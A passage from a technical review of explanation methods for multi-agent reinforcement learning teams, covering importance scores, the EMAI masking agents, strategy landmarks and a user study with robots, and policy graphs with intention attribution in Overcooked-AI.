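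They studied single agents, but for two robots the variance splits into a part for each robot's average effect and a remainder that comes from their interaction. The remainder is about half of the variance at the box (12.25 of 24.75), a third at the fire, and zero at the door. This split works with any number of actions, but it loses the sign of the interaction. Sampling fails when success is rare. If nine robots have two million joint actions and only one works, 1,000 random samples will almost certainly miss it.

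### Replacing actions with random ones

Researchers can also measure importance without Q-values, by making an agent act at random for a while and seeing how much reward is lost. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of time step t as

c(t, n) = E[reward if the agent follows its policy] − E[reward if its next n actions are random]

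where E is the expected total from step t onward, with later rewards counting for less. To estimate it, a program does the following:

1. It runs the agent up to step t and saves the state of the simulator.
2. It lets the agent continue normally for a fixed number of steps and adds up the reward.
3. It returns to the saved state, makes n random moves, and then lets the agent continue. It repeats this until the average reward is precise enough.
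4. It subtracts the average in step 3 from the total in step 2.

The number of steps to simulate depends on the discount. If each step's reward counts 1 percent less than the one before, stopping after 459 steps leaves out about 1 percent of the expected difference, assuming the differences are spread evenly over time.

Grushin and colleagues compared criticality with a quick score for single agents in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. The quick score, which is close to the one in HIGHLIGHTS, is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, or log probabilities for agents that output probabilities. They describe the relationship as noisy and weak. In Pong, one agent's quick score underestimated some important situations. This is a reason to doubt the usual importance score even for single agents.

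The number of random actions matters too. For one Beamrider agent, a single random action usually did very little harm, while 16 in a row were usually enough to hurt performance. With teams, a longer disturbance can also disrupt cooperation that no single step fully contains. For example, if one robot holds a door for another that arrives ten steps later, ten random steps would disrupt their cooperation.

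A team version could randomize one robot, then the other, then both. This extension is untested, but its results for the three situations are easy to work out. Suppose both robots' policies are to act, and a random robot acts or waits with equal probability for one step. The expected losses are:

| Situation | Robot 1 random | Robot 2 random | Both random | Separate losses minus joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
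| Box | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Fire | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Door | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column is exactly a quarter of the interaction term, so a simulator can recover that term without Q-values. Randomizing one robot at a time gives no information about the fire. Testing every robot and every pair in a team of nine takes 45 disturbances at each moment, each repeated many times. That may be practical in a grid world, but not in a slow simulator.

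*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids these repeated trials by training a second set of agents. Its method, EMAI, gives each agent in the original team a "masking agent" that decides at every step whether to replace that agent's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for masking as many agents as possible while keeping the team's reward close to its normal level, which is estimated from 500 runs. An agent is important if its masking agent usually leaves its actions unchanged. EMAI requires only the action each agent takes for a given observation and an environment to train in.

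Because the masking agents learn together, they can in principle account for dependencies between agents. But Chen and colleagues combine the masking agents' values with a monotonic function, as in QMIX. At the fire, masking one robot is harmless only if the other is unmasked, and a monotonic function cannot represent this dependence exactly. Chen and colleagues note that other ways of combining the values would also work, and some are less restrictive.

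EMAI was tested on seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. Each test randomized, at every step, the action of the agent that a method rated most important, and compared the change in reward with the change from randomizing the action of an agent chosen at random. EMAI outperformed three other methods on every task, by 11 to 118 percent. In the largest battle, with 27 agents on the team, the other methods did about as well as choosing at random, or worse.

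This test favors EMAI because it uses the same kind of disturbance that the masking agents train on. In another test, the researchers added noise to the chosen agent's observations, and the team's reward again fell most with EMAI's choices. In a battle with eight agents, the reward fell by 1.43 on average, against 0.41 to 0.53 for the other methods. Both tests disturb only one agent at a time, so neither can show whether EMAI finds pairs of agents that can substitute for each other.

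For a summary, EMAI is most useful for deciding which agent to point out. In a football replay, it marked the player carrying the ball, then the one running to receive a pass, then the one who scored. In the large battle, it marked the units on the flanks, which were spreading out to half-surround the enemy. A viewer watching who shoots whom could easily miss this maneuver. Chen and colleagues showed replays with the marked agents to 36 people, and 75 percent thought EMAI's choices matched their intuition better than the others. Only 58 percent found them helpful for spotting flaws in the strategy. The study did not test whether participants could predict what the team would do.

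*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler measure called Agent Importance. At each step, a program copies the environment once per agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing, instead of taking a random action, while the others act as planned. The program records how much less reward the team receives on that step. An agent's importance is the average of this difference over an evaluation.

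The researchers compared Agent Importance with the Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory. The Shapley value is the average difference an agent makes when it joins each possible subgroup of the others, weighted by the subgroup's size. Because the number of subgroups grows exponentially, computing it for a single step took about two hours with 20 agents. Agent Importance needs only one extra copy of the environment per agent. In a food-collecting game and a warehouse simulation, it correlated strongly with both the Shapley value and the reward each agent had earned individually. When three agents in the food game had fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, it ranked them correctly.

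Those tests check whether the measure credits the right agents over a whole evaluation, but making a summary requires knowing which moments matter. Without the averaging, the difference at each step could serve as a score. If both robots act, that score would equal unilateral importance in the three situations, so it would not identify the fire as important. The Shapley value would, but it gives each robot the same score, 5, at the fire and at the box, so neither measure can replace the interaction term.

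A one-step difference also misses delayed effects. The warehouse simulation gives a reward only when a robot delivers a shelf, so the measure is zero when one robot blocks another's route before a delivery. Mahjoub and colleagues point out that an agent doing nothing can still be in the way, and that some simulators have no "do nothing" action. Copying the environment also takes a lot of memory if the simulator is large.

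Replacing the robot's action with a random one would flag the open stairwell every time the robot drove past it, as the original HIGHLIGHTS score would. One remedy is to draw the replacement from the actions the agent is likely to take. *CARL* (2025) reports that, for a single language-model agent that searches the web, resampling most actions made little difference to the reward, while resampling a small subset made a large difference. In a team, the replacements could come from the robots' own policies in the same way, but if those policies always chose the same action in a given situation, no moment would count as critical.

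### Choosing moments that differ

A team summary can be as repetitive as a single robot's. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces repetition using a measure of similarity between states, which is harder to define for a team.

The obvious measure of how much two moments differ is the distance between their joint states, each of which lists every robot's position. Suppose two identical vehicles stand 1 and 9 meters along a corridor. If they swap places, the situation is the same for practical purposes, but the distance between the two lists is about 11.3 (√(8² + 8²)), so the summary could keep both clips as if they were different. Matching each vehicle with the nearest one in the other state before measuring would fix this. A third robot moving around a distant room would still make every state look new, so the distance should probably count only the robots that matter at that moment.

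A summary could also keep the best clip for each subgroup of agents, such as the drone with the first vehicle, the drone with the second, and both vehicles together. The interaction term or the paired random actions could identify the subgroups. Three robots form only seven subgroups, including single robots and the whole team, but nine form 511, so a large team would need a limit, such as the five subgroups with the highest total importance. No published summary method appears to select clips this way.

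A summary could also show one clip for each kind of interaction, such as robots needing each other, standing in for each other, getting in each other's way or acting alone. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) took a similar approach for a single agent. Some of its summaries showed only one kind of interesting moment, and another included one highlight of each kind. Each highlight lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds.

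Neither approach would necessarily show the team's different strategies. The two ground vehicles in the rescue example sometimes swap roles, and a summary that shows each important moment once could take all its clips from runs with the same division of work. A program could avoid this by grouping whole runs by strategy, choosing the most important moments within each group, and labeling them with the group's share of runs. *IxDRL* (2023) provides part of the method. It groups runs by measures of how interesting their moments are, and in three tests, including a custom combat task in StarCraft II, the groups showed distinct behaviors. It did not show that this would separate the strategies of several independent agents. That would require the grouping to include which agent did what, since two runs with the roles reversed can look equally interesting throughout.

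## Landmark states for a human joining a robot team

Someone joining a team needs to know which plan the others will follow. Pandya and colleagues therefore group a team's runs by strategy and summarize each group separately, using a few pictures of the joint state with a line of text between them. They studied one person working with one or more robots and describe their method as a multi-agent extension of policy summarization.

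Pandya and colleagues open with the example of two friends moving boxes out to a van. Neither can carry a box and hold a door open at once, so they stop to agree on who does what. Robots could agree on their roles in advance, but a person working with them would not know what they had chosen. Earlier robots mostly watched the person and replanned, which leaves the choice of plan to the person. Pandya's group wanted a robot that could propose a plan, possibly one the person would not have thought of, and still adapt if the person did something else.

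### Sorting runs into strategies

The method assumes that the joint policy depends on a strategy z, a list of numbers that stands for the plan. The same joint state can then lead to different joint actions under different values of z. If Rᵢ is agent i's total reward, the condition for a Nash equilibrium is that, for every agent i and every alternative strategy zᵢ:

Rᵢ(z₁\*, …, zᵢ\*, …, z_N\*) ≥ Rᵢ(z₁\*, …, zᵢ, …, z_N\*)

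Several combinations can meet this condition, as with the two ground vehicles in the rescue example. A person driving one of those vehicles therefore has to know which plan the robots follow.

The summary takes five steps:

1. The researchers collect runs by the whole team, each with its strategy z. The runs can come from people doing the task together or from a program that computes equilibria. A run written out as one long list of numbers can also serve as its own z.
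2. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the strategies into k clusters so that each lies as close as possible to the average of its cluster, the cluster center.
3. Silhouette analysis chooses k. It compares a strategy's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b), using the score (b − a)/max(a, b). With a = 1 and b = 4 the score is 0.75, and a score near 0 means that the strategy lies on the border between two clusters. The k with the highest average score wins.
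4. For each cluster, a program divides the state space into discrete cells, groups the states along the cluster's runs, and returns a preset number of landmark states.
5. The researchers put the landmarks into words and ask ChatGPT to describe what happens between each one and the next.

The numbers in z limit how good the clusters can be. If z is the written-out run, two runs with the same division of work can be far apart because one robot started a few seconds late. Clustering may also merge a plan that appears in very few runs into a neighboring cluster.

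The text was added because people in the pilot studies asked for it. In one example from the maze task, ChatGPT received the rules of the game, the grid positions of both players at two landmarks, and a request for a description of under 15 words. It replied that one player moves to the upper button and the other goes to collect the upper jewel. This is correct but omits that the door stays open only while someone stands on the button. Writing out each landmark by hand would also be slow for bigger tasks, and Pandya and colleagues suggest using a model that can read images. *CoRI* (2025) does this for a single robot that physically works with a person. Without a description of the task, a vision-language model interprets the camera image with the planned motion drawn into it, and a language model turns the result into a spoken explanation.

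### Landmarks by definition and by procedure

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) introduced policy landmarks to summarize a single agent's plans. A landmark is a fact that becomes true in every possible run of the policy. For a trip to the airport, the summary might list the station, the shuttle stop, the airport, the gate and boarding, in that order. "In a taxi" would be a landmark only if the policy always uses a taxi. It would then count even though there are other ways to catch the flight.

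Their program derives the landmarks from a model of the task instead of from recordings. It builds a simplified planning problem with one action for each state the policy can reach. Each action requires that state and adds every fact the policy's own action could make true. Once a fact is true, it stays true. Every real run corresponds to a plan in the simplified problem, so a fact that all those plans need must be true at some point in every real run. The program therefore finds only genuine landmarks, though it may miss some.

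In one set of benchmark problems, about a car with unreliable tires, this reduced an average of 3,973 reachable states to 6.25 landmarks. Sreedharan and colleagues also asked people recruited online to pick the four of 13 facts that would best summarize a policy. The 41 participants who passed a comprehension check chose landmarks in 125 of 164 picks (76 percent). Picking at random would have given 38 to 46 percent.

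Pandya and colleagues extend the idea to teams. They define a strategy landmark as a state, or a cluster of states, that every run in a strategy's cluster passes through. The user sets the number of landmarks for each strategy, and the program returns that many without checking that every run passes through them, even if the runs have no state in common.

Suppose in ten runs of one rescue strategy, the first vehicle leaves the hall by the north door six times and by the south door four times. Neither door is a landmark under the definition, but the procedure could still return a picture of the vehicle at the north door, which a person would reasonably take as part of the plan. If the procedure averaged the two groups of positions, it could return a point in the wall between the doors.

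Allowing a cluster of states to count as a landmark does not solve this, because a large enough cluster includes a state from every run. For example, "at the north door or the south door" is true in all ten runs. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that any policy has a set of landmarks, joined by "or", that covers every state it can reach, and they avoid this problem by using only single facts. For landmarks that come from recordings, a program could count the share of runs that pass through each one and drop or label those below 100 percent. Pandya and colleagues report no such count.

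The strict definition would be attractive for a team because its landmarks would tend to fall where robots have to coordinate, and finding them would not require computing Q-values. Suppose the drone surveys the roof while a vehicle clears a corridor, and either may finish first. The runs then share few joint states along the way, because each robot's progress varies independently. They share more where the task forces robots to be in particular places at the same moment, such as the drone and the vehicle both beside the victim. Strict landmarks would, however, miss useful work that robots do separately.

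A strict landmark can also be uninformative. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that if neither the task nor the policy is random, every state the policy visits is a landmark. The states shared across a strategy's runs are informative only when there are enough varied runs.

### Where the strategies part

A landmark of one strategy can also be a landmark of the others. Every run of every strategy begins in the same place, for instance. To find the states that tell strategies apart, Pandya and colleagues use a separate score, which they set out in an appendix. It adapts an earlier method for single agents that looks for critical states, where the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. The new score looks for states where the preferred actions depend on the strategy:

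(1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D_KL(π(· | s, zᵢ) ‖ π(· | s, zⱼ)) > t

π(· | s, zᵢ) is the probability of each action in state s under strategy i, and k is the number of strategies. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The user sets the threshold t.

In an example with invented numbers, the two ground vehicles stand at a fork, and two strategies divide the work between them in opposite ways. Under each strategy, the vehicles follow its division with probability 0.9 and the reverse with probability 0.1. The divergence between the strategies is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 in either direction, so the score is 2 × 1.76/4 ≈ 0.88. In a corridor where both strategies send the vehicles straight on, the score is 0.

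Pandya and colleagues found that the states this score selects are branching points, usually the last moment before the agents commit to one plan. They use these states only to choose the first landmark of each strategy. A picture of a branching point looks the same under every plan, so the viewer also needs the next landmark to identify the plan.

A value gap like the one HIGHLIGHTS uses would not show that the team has two equally good plans at the fork. Suppose either division of work has a Q-value of 10, sending both vehicles to the victim has a Q-value of 4, and sending both to the fire has a Q-value of 0. The gap between the best and worst joint actions is 10, which would flag the moment, but the clip would show only the division of work the team used in that run. The gap between the two best joint actions is 0, which would not flag the moment. The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm in *I Don't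 Think So* would detect that the two plans choose different actions, but it ranks disagreements by how much their outcomes differ in value, and here the outcomes are equally good. The chart of the most likely path from Boggess and colleagues would also show only one of the two plans.

The strategy-critical score can understate the importance of a fork when there are many strategies. If one of ten strategies departs from the other nine at a fork, only 18 of the 100 pairs in the average differ, and the score in the example falls from 0.88 to 0.32. The fork could then miss the threshold, even though it contains the branch a newcomer is least likely to expect. Pandya and colleagues note that choosing which strategies to explain may become difficult when there are many.

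Landmarks and branching points are not meant to show danger. If a wall sags in one run out of twenty, no strict landmark can include it, and if every strategy has the robots back away, its strategy-critical score is low. A person joining the team would still want to know about the sagging wall, and selecting states by value gap would probably catch it.

### The maze and the crossing

Pandya and colleagues tested the method on two computer tasks. In one, a maze, a person and a robot must each collect a jewel and carry it to a different exit. A door blocks each jewel and opens only while someone stands on a button elsewhere, so each player has to help the other. The players can collect the jewels in either order, and either player can fetch either jewel.

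The runs came from pairs of people. Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021) had used them in *Co-GAIL* to train a robot that estimates its partner's hidden strategy. They reported success rates of 85 to 100 percent with people, but tested only four people, who played repeatedly. In a pilot study by Pandya and colleagues, the same robot finished the task with only 25 percent of participants under one of the strategies.

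They therefore used the trained model only to find the strategies, and wrote a simple planner for each one that moves the robot from landmark to landmark. The robot also estimates which landmark the person is heading for first. Suppose it initially gives the upper and lower buttons a probability of 0.5 each, and the person takes a step that has probability 0.6 if they are heading for the upper button and 0.2 if they are heading for the lower one. The robot's estimate for the upper button rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and a second such step raises it to 0.9.

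The summary is faithful almost by design because the robot navigates by the same landmarks that the person sees. The maze results are therefore stronger evidence about explaining a planner built from landmarks than about summarizing a neural network whose behavior nobody designed.

In the navigation task, one person and two robots start in different places, and each has to reach their own goal without colliding. None of them depends on the others' help. A game solver computed a local equilibrium, which no agent can improve on by a small change to its own plan, from each of 500 slightly different starting positions. Silhouette analysis sorted the results into three clusters. The robots in this task kept to their plan without estimating the person's.

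### The study

The researchers recruited 49 people to play both games in person with a video game controller. Technical errors left data from 43 people in each task, divided among four conditions with 7 to 14 people in each:

- **Landmark images** showed the landmark states with the text between them.
- **Landmark videos** showed a run at the center of the cluster, which froze for 10 seconds at each landmark while the text appeared.
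- **Videos** showed the same run without stopping.
- **No explanation** gave participants only the rules.

In each task, participants first saw an explanation of one strategy and played a game. The robot then guided them through the remaining strategies in random order, with an explanation before each game. Finally, they played with a new robot that followed a random strategy without announcing it. The researchers expected participants in the landmark conditions to finish the first game faster, follow the robot's suggestions more closely and finish faster with the new robot. They also expected any explanation to lead people to try more strategies.

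| Measure | Maze | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time in first game | Both landmark conditions faster than no explanation; videos not | All three explanations faster than none |
| Rated fluency of first game | No significant difference (p = 0.12) | All three explanations rated above none |
| Following the suggested strategy | Landmark images above videos | No significant difference (p = 0.94) |
| Number of strategies tried | Both landmark conditions above no explanation; videos not | All three explanations above none |
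| Time with the new partner | No significant difference (p = 0.79) | No significant difference (p = 0.29) |

The clearest result is that an explanation helped in the first game. The type of explanation accounted for 25 percent of the variation in maze times and 67 percent in navigation times. The navigation figure is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers removed outliers before each analysis, leaving only 34 of the 43 participants, judging by the reported statistics. The comparisons between individual conditions also gave p-values of 0.03 to 0.04, which is surprisingly weak evidence for such a large overall effect.

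There is less evidence that landmarks were better than plain video. In the maze, the only significant difference was that people followed the robot's suggestions more often after seeing landmark images. Pandya and colleagues argue that landmarks help understanding more than video does, because average results were better and times varied less. With about ten people in each condition, this is only suggestive. In navigation, all three explanations worked about equally well, which the researchers attribute to the task being simple.

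The number of strategies participants tried depended partly on whether anyone suggested new ones. Those who received no explanation got no suggestions and tended to repeat their first strategy. The comparison shows that a robot can lead people to explore, but not that they understood the strategies better.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of choosing the right states, because the landmark conditions included text that the videos lacked, and the landmark videos gave people more time to look. A comparison with randomly chosen states, using the same kind of text and viewing time, would test the selection rule itself.

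The null result with the new partner matters most to anyone hoping a summary will prepare people for an unfamiliar team. Pandya and colleagues suggest that participants had learned the maze well enough to adapt after playing it four times. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compared three ways of familiarizing people with an AI teammate and found a similar pattern, with the groups' strategies differing most in the first two rounds and converging in the last two. Summaries may therefore matter most when people get only one attempt, or when practice is dangerous.

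Explanations that help novices may hurt experts. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which novices did better when given explanations of the agent's status, but not when shown its whole decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations, presumably because the extra information disrupted their coordination. People rated agents that gave explanations more highly whether or not the explanations helped, so favorable ratings are weak evidence that a summary improves teamwork.

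### Work since 2024

The landmark study appears to have no direct sequel. Pandya's later work turned to how robots influence people through their actions. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024), for example, concerns the safety problems that arise when a robot's movements change what a person does. Pandya's doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), treats influence over a person's single actions, goals, and strategy as three levels. The study's other lead author, Michelle Zhao, wrote a thesis, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026), that moves from robots that communicate their capabilities to robots that recognize when they are uncertain and ask for help.

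Other researchers have the agent work out the person's strategy instead. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 participants each played three four-minute rounds, one with an agent that adapts to its partner's strategy and one with each of two other agents. Teams scored significantly higher with the adaptive agent than with either of the others. The study did not include an agent that explains its plan, so its results can't be used to judge which approach works better. An adaptive agent leaves the person to discover alternative strategies unaided, which participants without guidance in the maze rarely did.

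## Graphs of each agent's behavior in Overcooked

A policy graph covers everything an agent did in a set of recordings, unlike clips and landmarks. Researchers in Barcelona have drawn a separate policy graph for each agent in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks cooperate to make and deliver soup.

### Building a graph by counting

After someone has chosen the predicates, a program builds the graph in four steps:

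1. It lets the trained agent act for many episodes and records every state, the action taken there and the state that followed.
2. It translates each state into its abstract state, a list of predicate values that becomes a node of the graph.
3. For each node s, it counts how often the agent took action a and arrived at node s′.
4. It divides each count by the number of times the agent acted in s, which gives P(s′, a | s) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s). Every probability above zero becomes an edge.

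In one node from *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024), a cook holding a dish stands in front of the onions. It moves right 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, it tries to take an onion but fails because its hands are full, so that edge leads back to the same node. If the recordings contained this node 50 times, the cook would have moved right 40 times and tried to take an onion 10 times.

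Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, the method needs no Q-values and no access to the agent's network, so it also works on recordings of a person.

Hayes and Shah (2017) introduced the approach for robots in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. People supplied the predicates, and a program used the counts to answer questions in sentences, for example by stating that a robot moves north when it has the part and is south of the delivery area. Hayes and Shah checked these sentences against ones written by human experts.

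Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm to group states based on the agent's learned estimate of how good each state is. Their method requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. CAPS (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022; extended by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) groups states with a decision tree, then labels each node in words using predicates defined by people. Automatic grouping keeps the graph small, but Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, point out that the boundaries may mean little to a reader. For example, a tree might separate "high sugar" from "low sugar" at an arbitrary threshold.

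### Two cooks and ten predicates

In Overcooked-AI, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and carry it to a service counter. Both cooks receive the same reward, whoever does the work: 3 points for putting an onion in the pot or picking up a dish, 5 for collecting the soup and 20 for delivering it. A complete soup earns 37 points.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues trained one pair of cooks for each of five kitchens with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm. They built the graphs from 1,500 episodes per kitchen, each up to 400 steps long.

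| Kitchen | What it demands of the pair | Mean reward | Nodes, no partner predicates | Nodes, both partner predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | Sharing one pot in a cramped room | 388 | 475 | 1,734 |
| unident_s | Nothing, but dividing the work is faster | 758 | 202 | 900 |
| random0 | Passing items over a counter, because neither side has everything | 395 | 1,793 | 4,392 |
| random1 | Not blocking each other in narrow corridors | 266 | 2,663 | 8,566 |
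| random3 | The same, around a longer counter | 63 | 2,195 | 5,436 |

The pair in random3 earned fewer points per episode than two soups are worth, so its graph mostly describes agents that had not learned the task well.

The researchers defined ten predicates, most of which take more than two values. One gives what the cook is holding and another gives the state of the pot. Six more concern objects such as the onions, the dishes and the service counter, and give the action the cook should take next to reach them quickly, rather than their locations. This makes the graph easier to read, but it also means that an agent acting from the graph can find its way around the kitchen partly because the predicates already contain the directions.

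The last two predicates describe what the partner is holding and the compass direction in which it stands. To see whether they mattered, the researchers built four graphs for each kitchen, one with neither predicate, one with only the held object, one with only the direction, and one with both.

The ten predicates together allow 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800 abstract states. The recorded cooks reached only a few thousand of them, but even the smallest graph has 202 nodes, and one with 8,566 is too large for anyone to take in. Graphs of this size are more like databases than summaries, so the user has to query them for the relevant parts.

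### Three questions for one cook

Domènech i Vila and colleagues adapted three kinds of question from Hayes and Shah.

To answer "What will you do in situation X?", the method averages the action probabilities over all nodes that fit the description, weighting each node by how often it occurred. By this calculation, a cook holding soup in front of the service counter had a 94 percent probability of interacting with the counter.

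The answer to "When do you take action a?" lists every node where a is the most likely action. For "interact" in one graph, the list had 159 entries. The researchers suggest finding the smallest set of predicates that is enough to trigger the action, which would be much easier to read.

To answer "Why did you not take action a here?", the program looks for similar nodes where a is the most likely action and lists the predicates that differ. When Domènech i Vila and colleagues asked why a cook with a dish had not moved up, the answer was that the cook would have done so if the soup had been above it and the pot and the service counter had been to its right. They acknowledge that this is arguably not an explanation, and that the reason for the cook's actual move was not clear to them either.

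*pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) presents a free Python library that builds a graph from a simulator or a file of recorded steps, draws it and answers the three questions. In the demonstration, the user watches the game next to the graph, where the cook's current node is shown in red.

All three questions are about one cook, so a user can ask what a cook does when its partner is holding a dish, but not which of the two usually fetches the dishes. The Overcooked papers also do not test whether people understand the answers.

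### An agent that acts from the graph

To test each graph's fidelity, the researchers turned it into a surrogate agent that looks up its current node and chooses an action from it. A greedy version always takes the node's most frequent action, while a stochastic version samples an action from the recorded probabilities. If the surrogate reaches an abstract state that is not in the graph, it uses a node that differs in only one predicate, or acts at random if there is none. The researchers ran the surrogates for 500 episodes per kitchen and compared their rewards with the original agents' rewards.

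The greedy surrogates consistently outscored the originals in simple and unident_s. This is a fidelity problem, because a reader of the greedy graph would think the cook is more decisive and capable than it is.

In random1, the stochastic surrogates scored almost as well as the original agents, but the greedy ones failed. Domènech i Vila and colleagues attribute this to the greedy surrogates always choosing the same action in a given state. Perhaps two cooks who meet in a corridor get past each other only because one of them eventually tries a different action, which a greedy surrogate never does. Gaps in the recordings cannot explain the failure, since the greedy surrogates spent at most 0.3 percent of their steps in states missing from the graph.

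Another failure occurred in random0 when the partner's held object was the only partner predicate. The greedy surrogate spent 30.6 percent of its steps in just 37 unfamiliar states, probably because it got stuck. The researchers conclude that stochastic graphs are more reliable and should be used for explanations, although they are harder to read because each node has several possible actions.

Two agents can earn similar rewards and still behave differently. The group had previously tried the test on Cartpole, a task in which one agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The original succeeded in 78.65 percent of attempts and the surrogate in 78.16 percent, but the correlation between their average movements was 0.26 for the cart and 0.55 for the pole.

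Evaluating an agent's graph is also harder in a team, because both cooks receive the same reward. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also studied a PPO agent trained with a partner that imitated recorded human play. In unident_s, this agent never learned the task and its partner did all the work. The pair still averaged 102 points, and replacing the useless agent with its surrogate lowered that average by only 11 to 14 points. Judged by team reward alone, the graph would therefore seem fairly good, although it describes a cook that contributes nothing. Counting each cook's own deliveries and onions would avoid this.

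### What the partner predicates changed

Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that surrogates did not need partner predicates in most kitchens, though including the partner's direction raised their median score or made it more consistent in several cases. They report that surrogates needed the partner's direction to do well in random0, where the cooks depend on each other.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report numbers for three of the kitchens. The table shows how many points the surrogate gained or lost compared with the original agent. Their formula implies the opposite signs, but in random0 the losses equal the original agent's entire score, which only makes sense if the surrogate earned nothing.

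| Kitchen and agent | Original | No partner predicates | Held object | Direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple, PPO partner | 388 | −19 | −16 | −8 | −4 |
| simple, human-like partner | 251 | −61 | −35 | −25 | −7 |
| random0, PPO partner | 395 | −20 | −16 | −12 | −20 |
| random0, human-like partner | 108 | −108 | −108 | +1 | +9 |
| unident_s, PPO partner | 758 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The clearest result is for the human-like partner in random0, where the surrogate scored nothing without the partner's direction and matched the original with it. For the PPO pair in the same kitchen, the surrogates lost only 3 to 5 percent of the original score with any of the predicate sets, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that surrogates needed the direction. The type of surrogate may explain the difference, because the earlier paper mentions the improvement in random0 for greedy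 surrogates, while the later one describes surrogates that sample their actions. The losses for the PPO pairs are exact whole percentages of the original score, which suggests that they were computed from rounded ratios.

The partner's direction may help in random0 for reasons other than the cook watching where its partner is. Any extra predicate divides the agent's situations more finely, and the partner's direction also hints at where the cook itself is standing. The number of nodes does not seem to explain the benefit. For the PPO pair in random0, the graph with the held object is larger than the one with the direction (3,089 nodes against 2,696), yet the larger graph's greedy surrogate was the one that got stuck. A control with an irrelevant predicate would show how much of the benefit comes from information about the partner.

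Partner predicates also make some fidelity scores worse. Domènech i Vila and colleagues measured the probability each graph assigned to the original agent's recorded runs, and the graphs without partner predicates scored best in every kitchen. The score covers both the cook's next action and the next abstract state, so adding partner predicates lowers it by increasing the number of possible next states.

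Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues separate the two parts using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For the PPO agent in the simple layout, adding both partner predicates reduced the uncertainty about its action from 1.68 to 1.43 bits, compared with 2.58 for an agent choosing among the six actions at random. The uncertainty about the next state rose from 0.44 to 1.02 bits. Choosing predicates by the combined score would therefore drop the partner predicates, even though they help predict the agent's actions.

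### Adding goals to the graph

Even a good prediction score gives no extra weight to important states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a traffic light, which earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks at random among the three directions other than up. Because green is rare, a graph that merges yellow with green has lower entropy than one that merges yellow with red, although only the second shows that the agent always goes up on green. The counts measure how often a state occurs and how predictable the action is, but not whether the choice matters. HIGHLIGHTS estimates that from Q-values.

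They therefore ask the user to name possible goals, which they call desires. Each goal is a set of abstract states with an action that would fulfill it there. "Deliver soup", for example, means interacting with the service counter while holding soup. The intention for goal d in state s is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfill d:

I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum is over all paths p through the graph from s to a state where action a_d would fulfill the goal, and P(p) is the product of the probabilities along the path. A program computes the sum backward from the goal and drops contributions below a cutoff, usually 0.0001.

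If a cook with an onion walks to the pot with probability 0.9 and then drops the onion in with probability 0.8, its intention to cook is 0.72. The user sets a commitment threshold, such as 0.5, below which the program attributes no intention. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behavior without an attributed intention. The calculation assumes that any path through the graph is possible, even one that joins parts of different runs that never occurred together.

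This makes it possible to say what the cook is trying to do, how, and why it takes a given action. For a cook with a dish at a finished pot, the program estimated a 0.82 probability of delivery and listed the plan as taking the soup, moving right, moving down and delivering.

In random0, with a threshold of 0.5, the program attributed an intention to the PPO cook on the side with the pots 77 percent of the time, and the cook fulfilled 91 percent of those intentions. Its partner could reach neither the pots nor the service counter, so none of the researchers' three goals applied to it. The researchers suggest adding goals such as placing an onion or a dish on the counter. Without such goals, the description omits the partner's half of the cooperation, even though random0 depends on cooperation more than the other kitchens do.

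These scores also did not reveal the failure described above. For the cook with the human-like partner in random0, they were nearly the same for all the predicate sets, although the surrogates built from two of those sets earned no reward. High attribution scores therefore can't replace running the surrogate.

The method was more useful for finding problems in a single run. In one episode with the human-like partner, the program found no intention for the cook between about steps 200 and 280. Both pots held finished soup, and the cook was waiting for a dish, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. Later the cook stood holding soup and repeatedly tried to pick up an onion, a situation missing from its graph. During the wait, the outcome depended on what the partner did, but the cook's graph showed only that the program found no intention for it.

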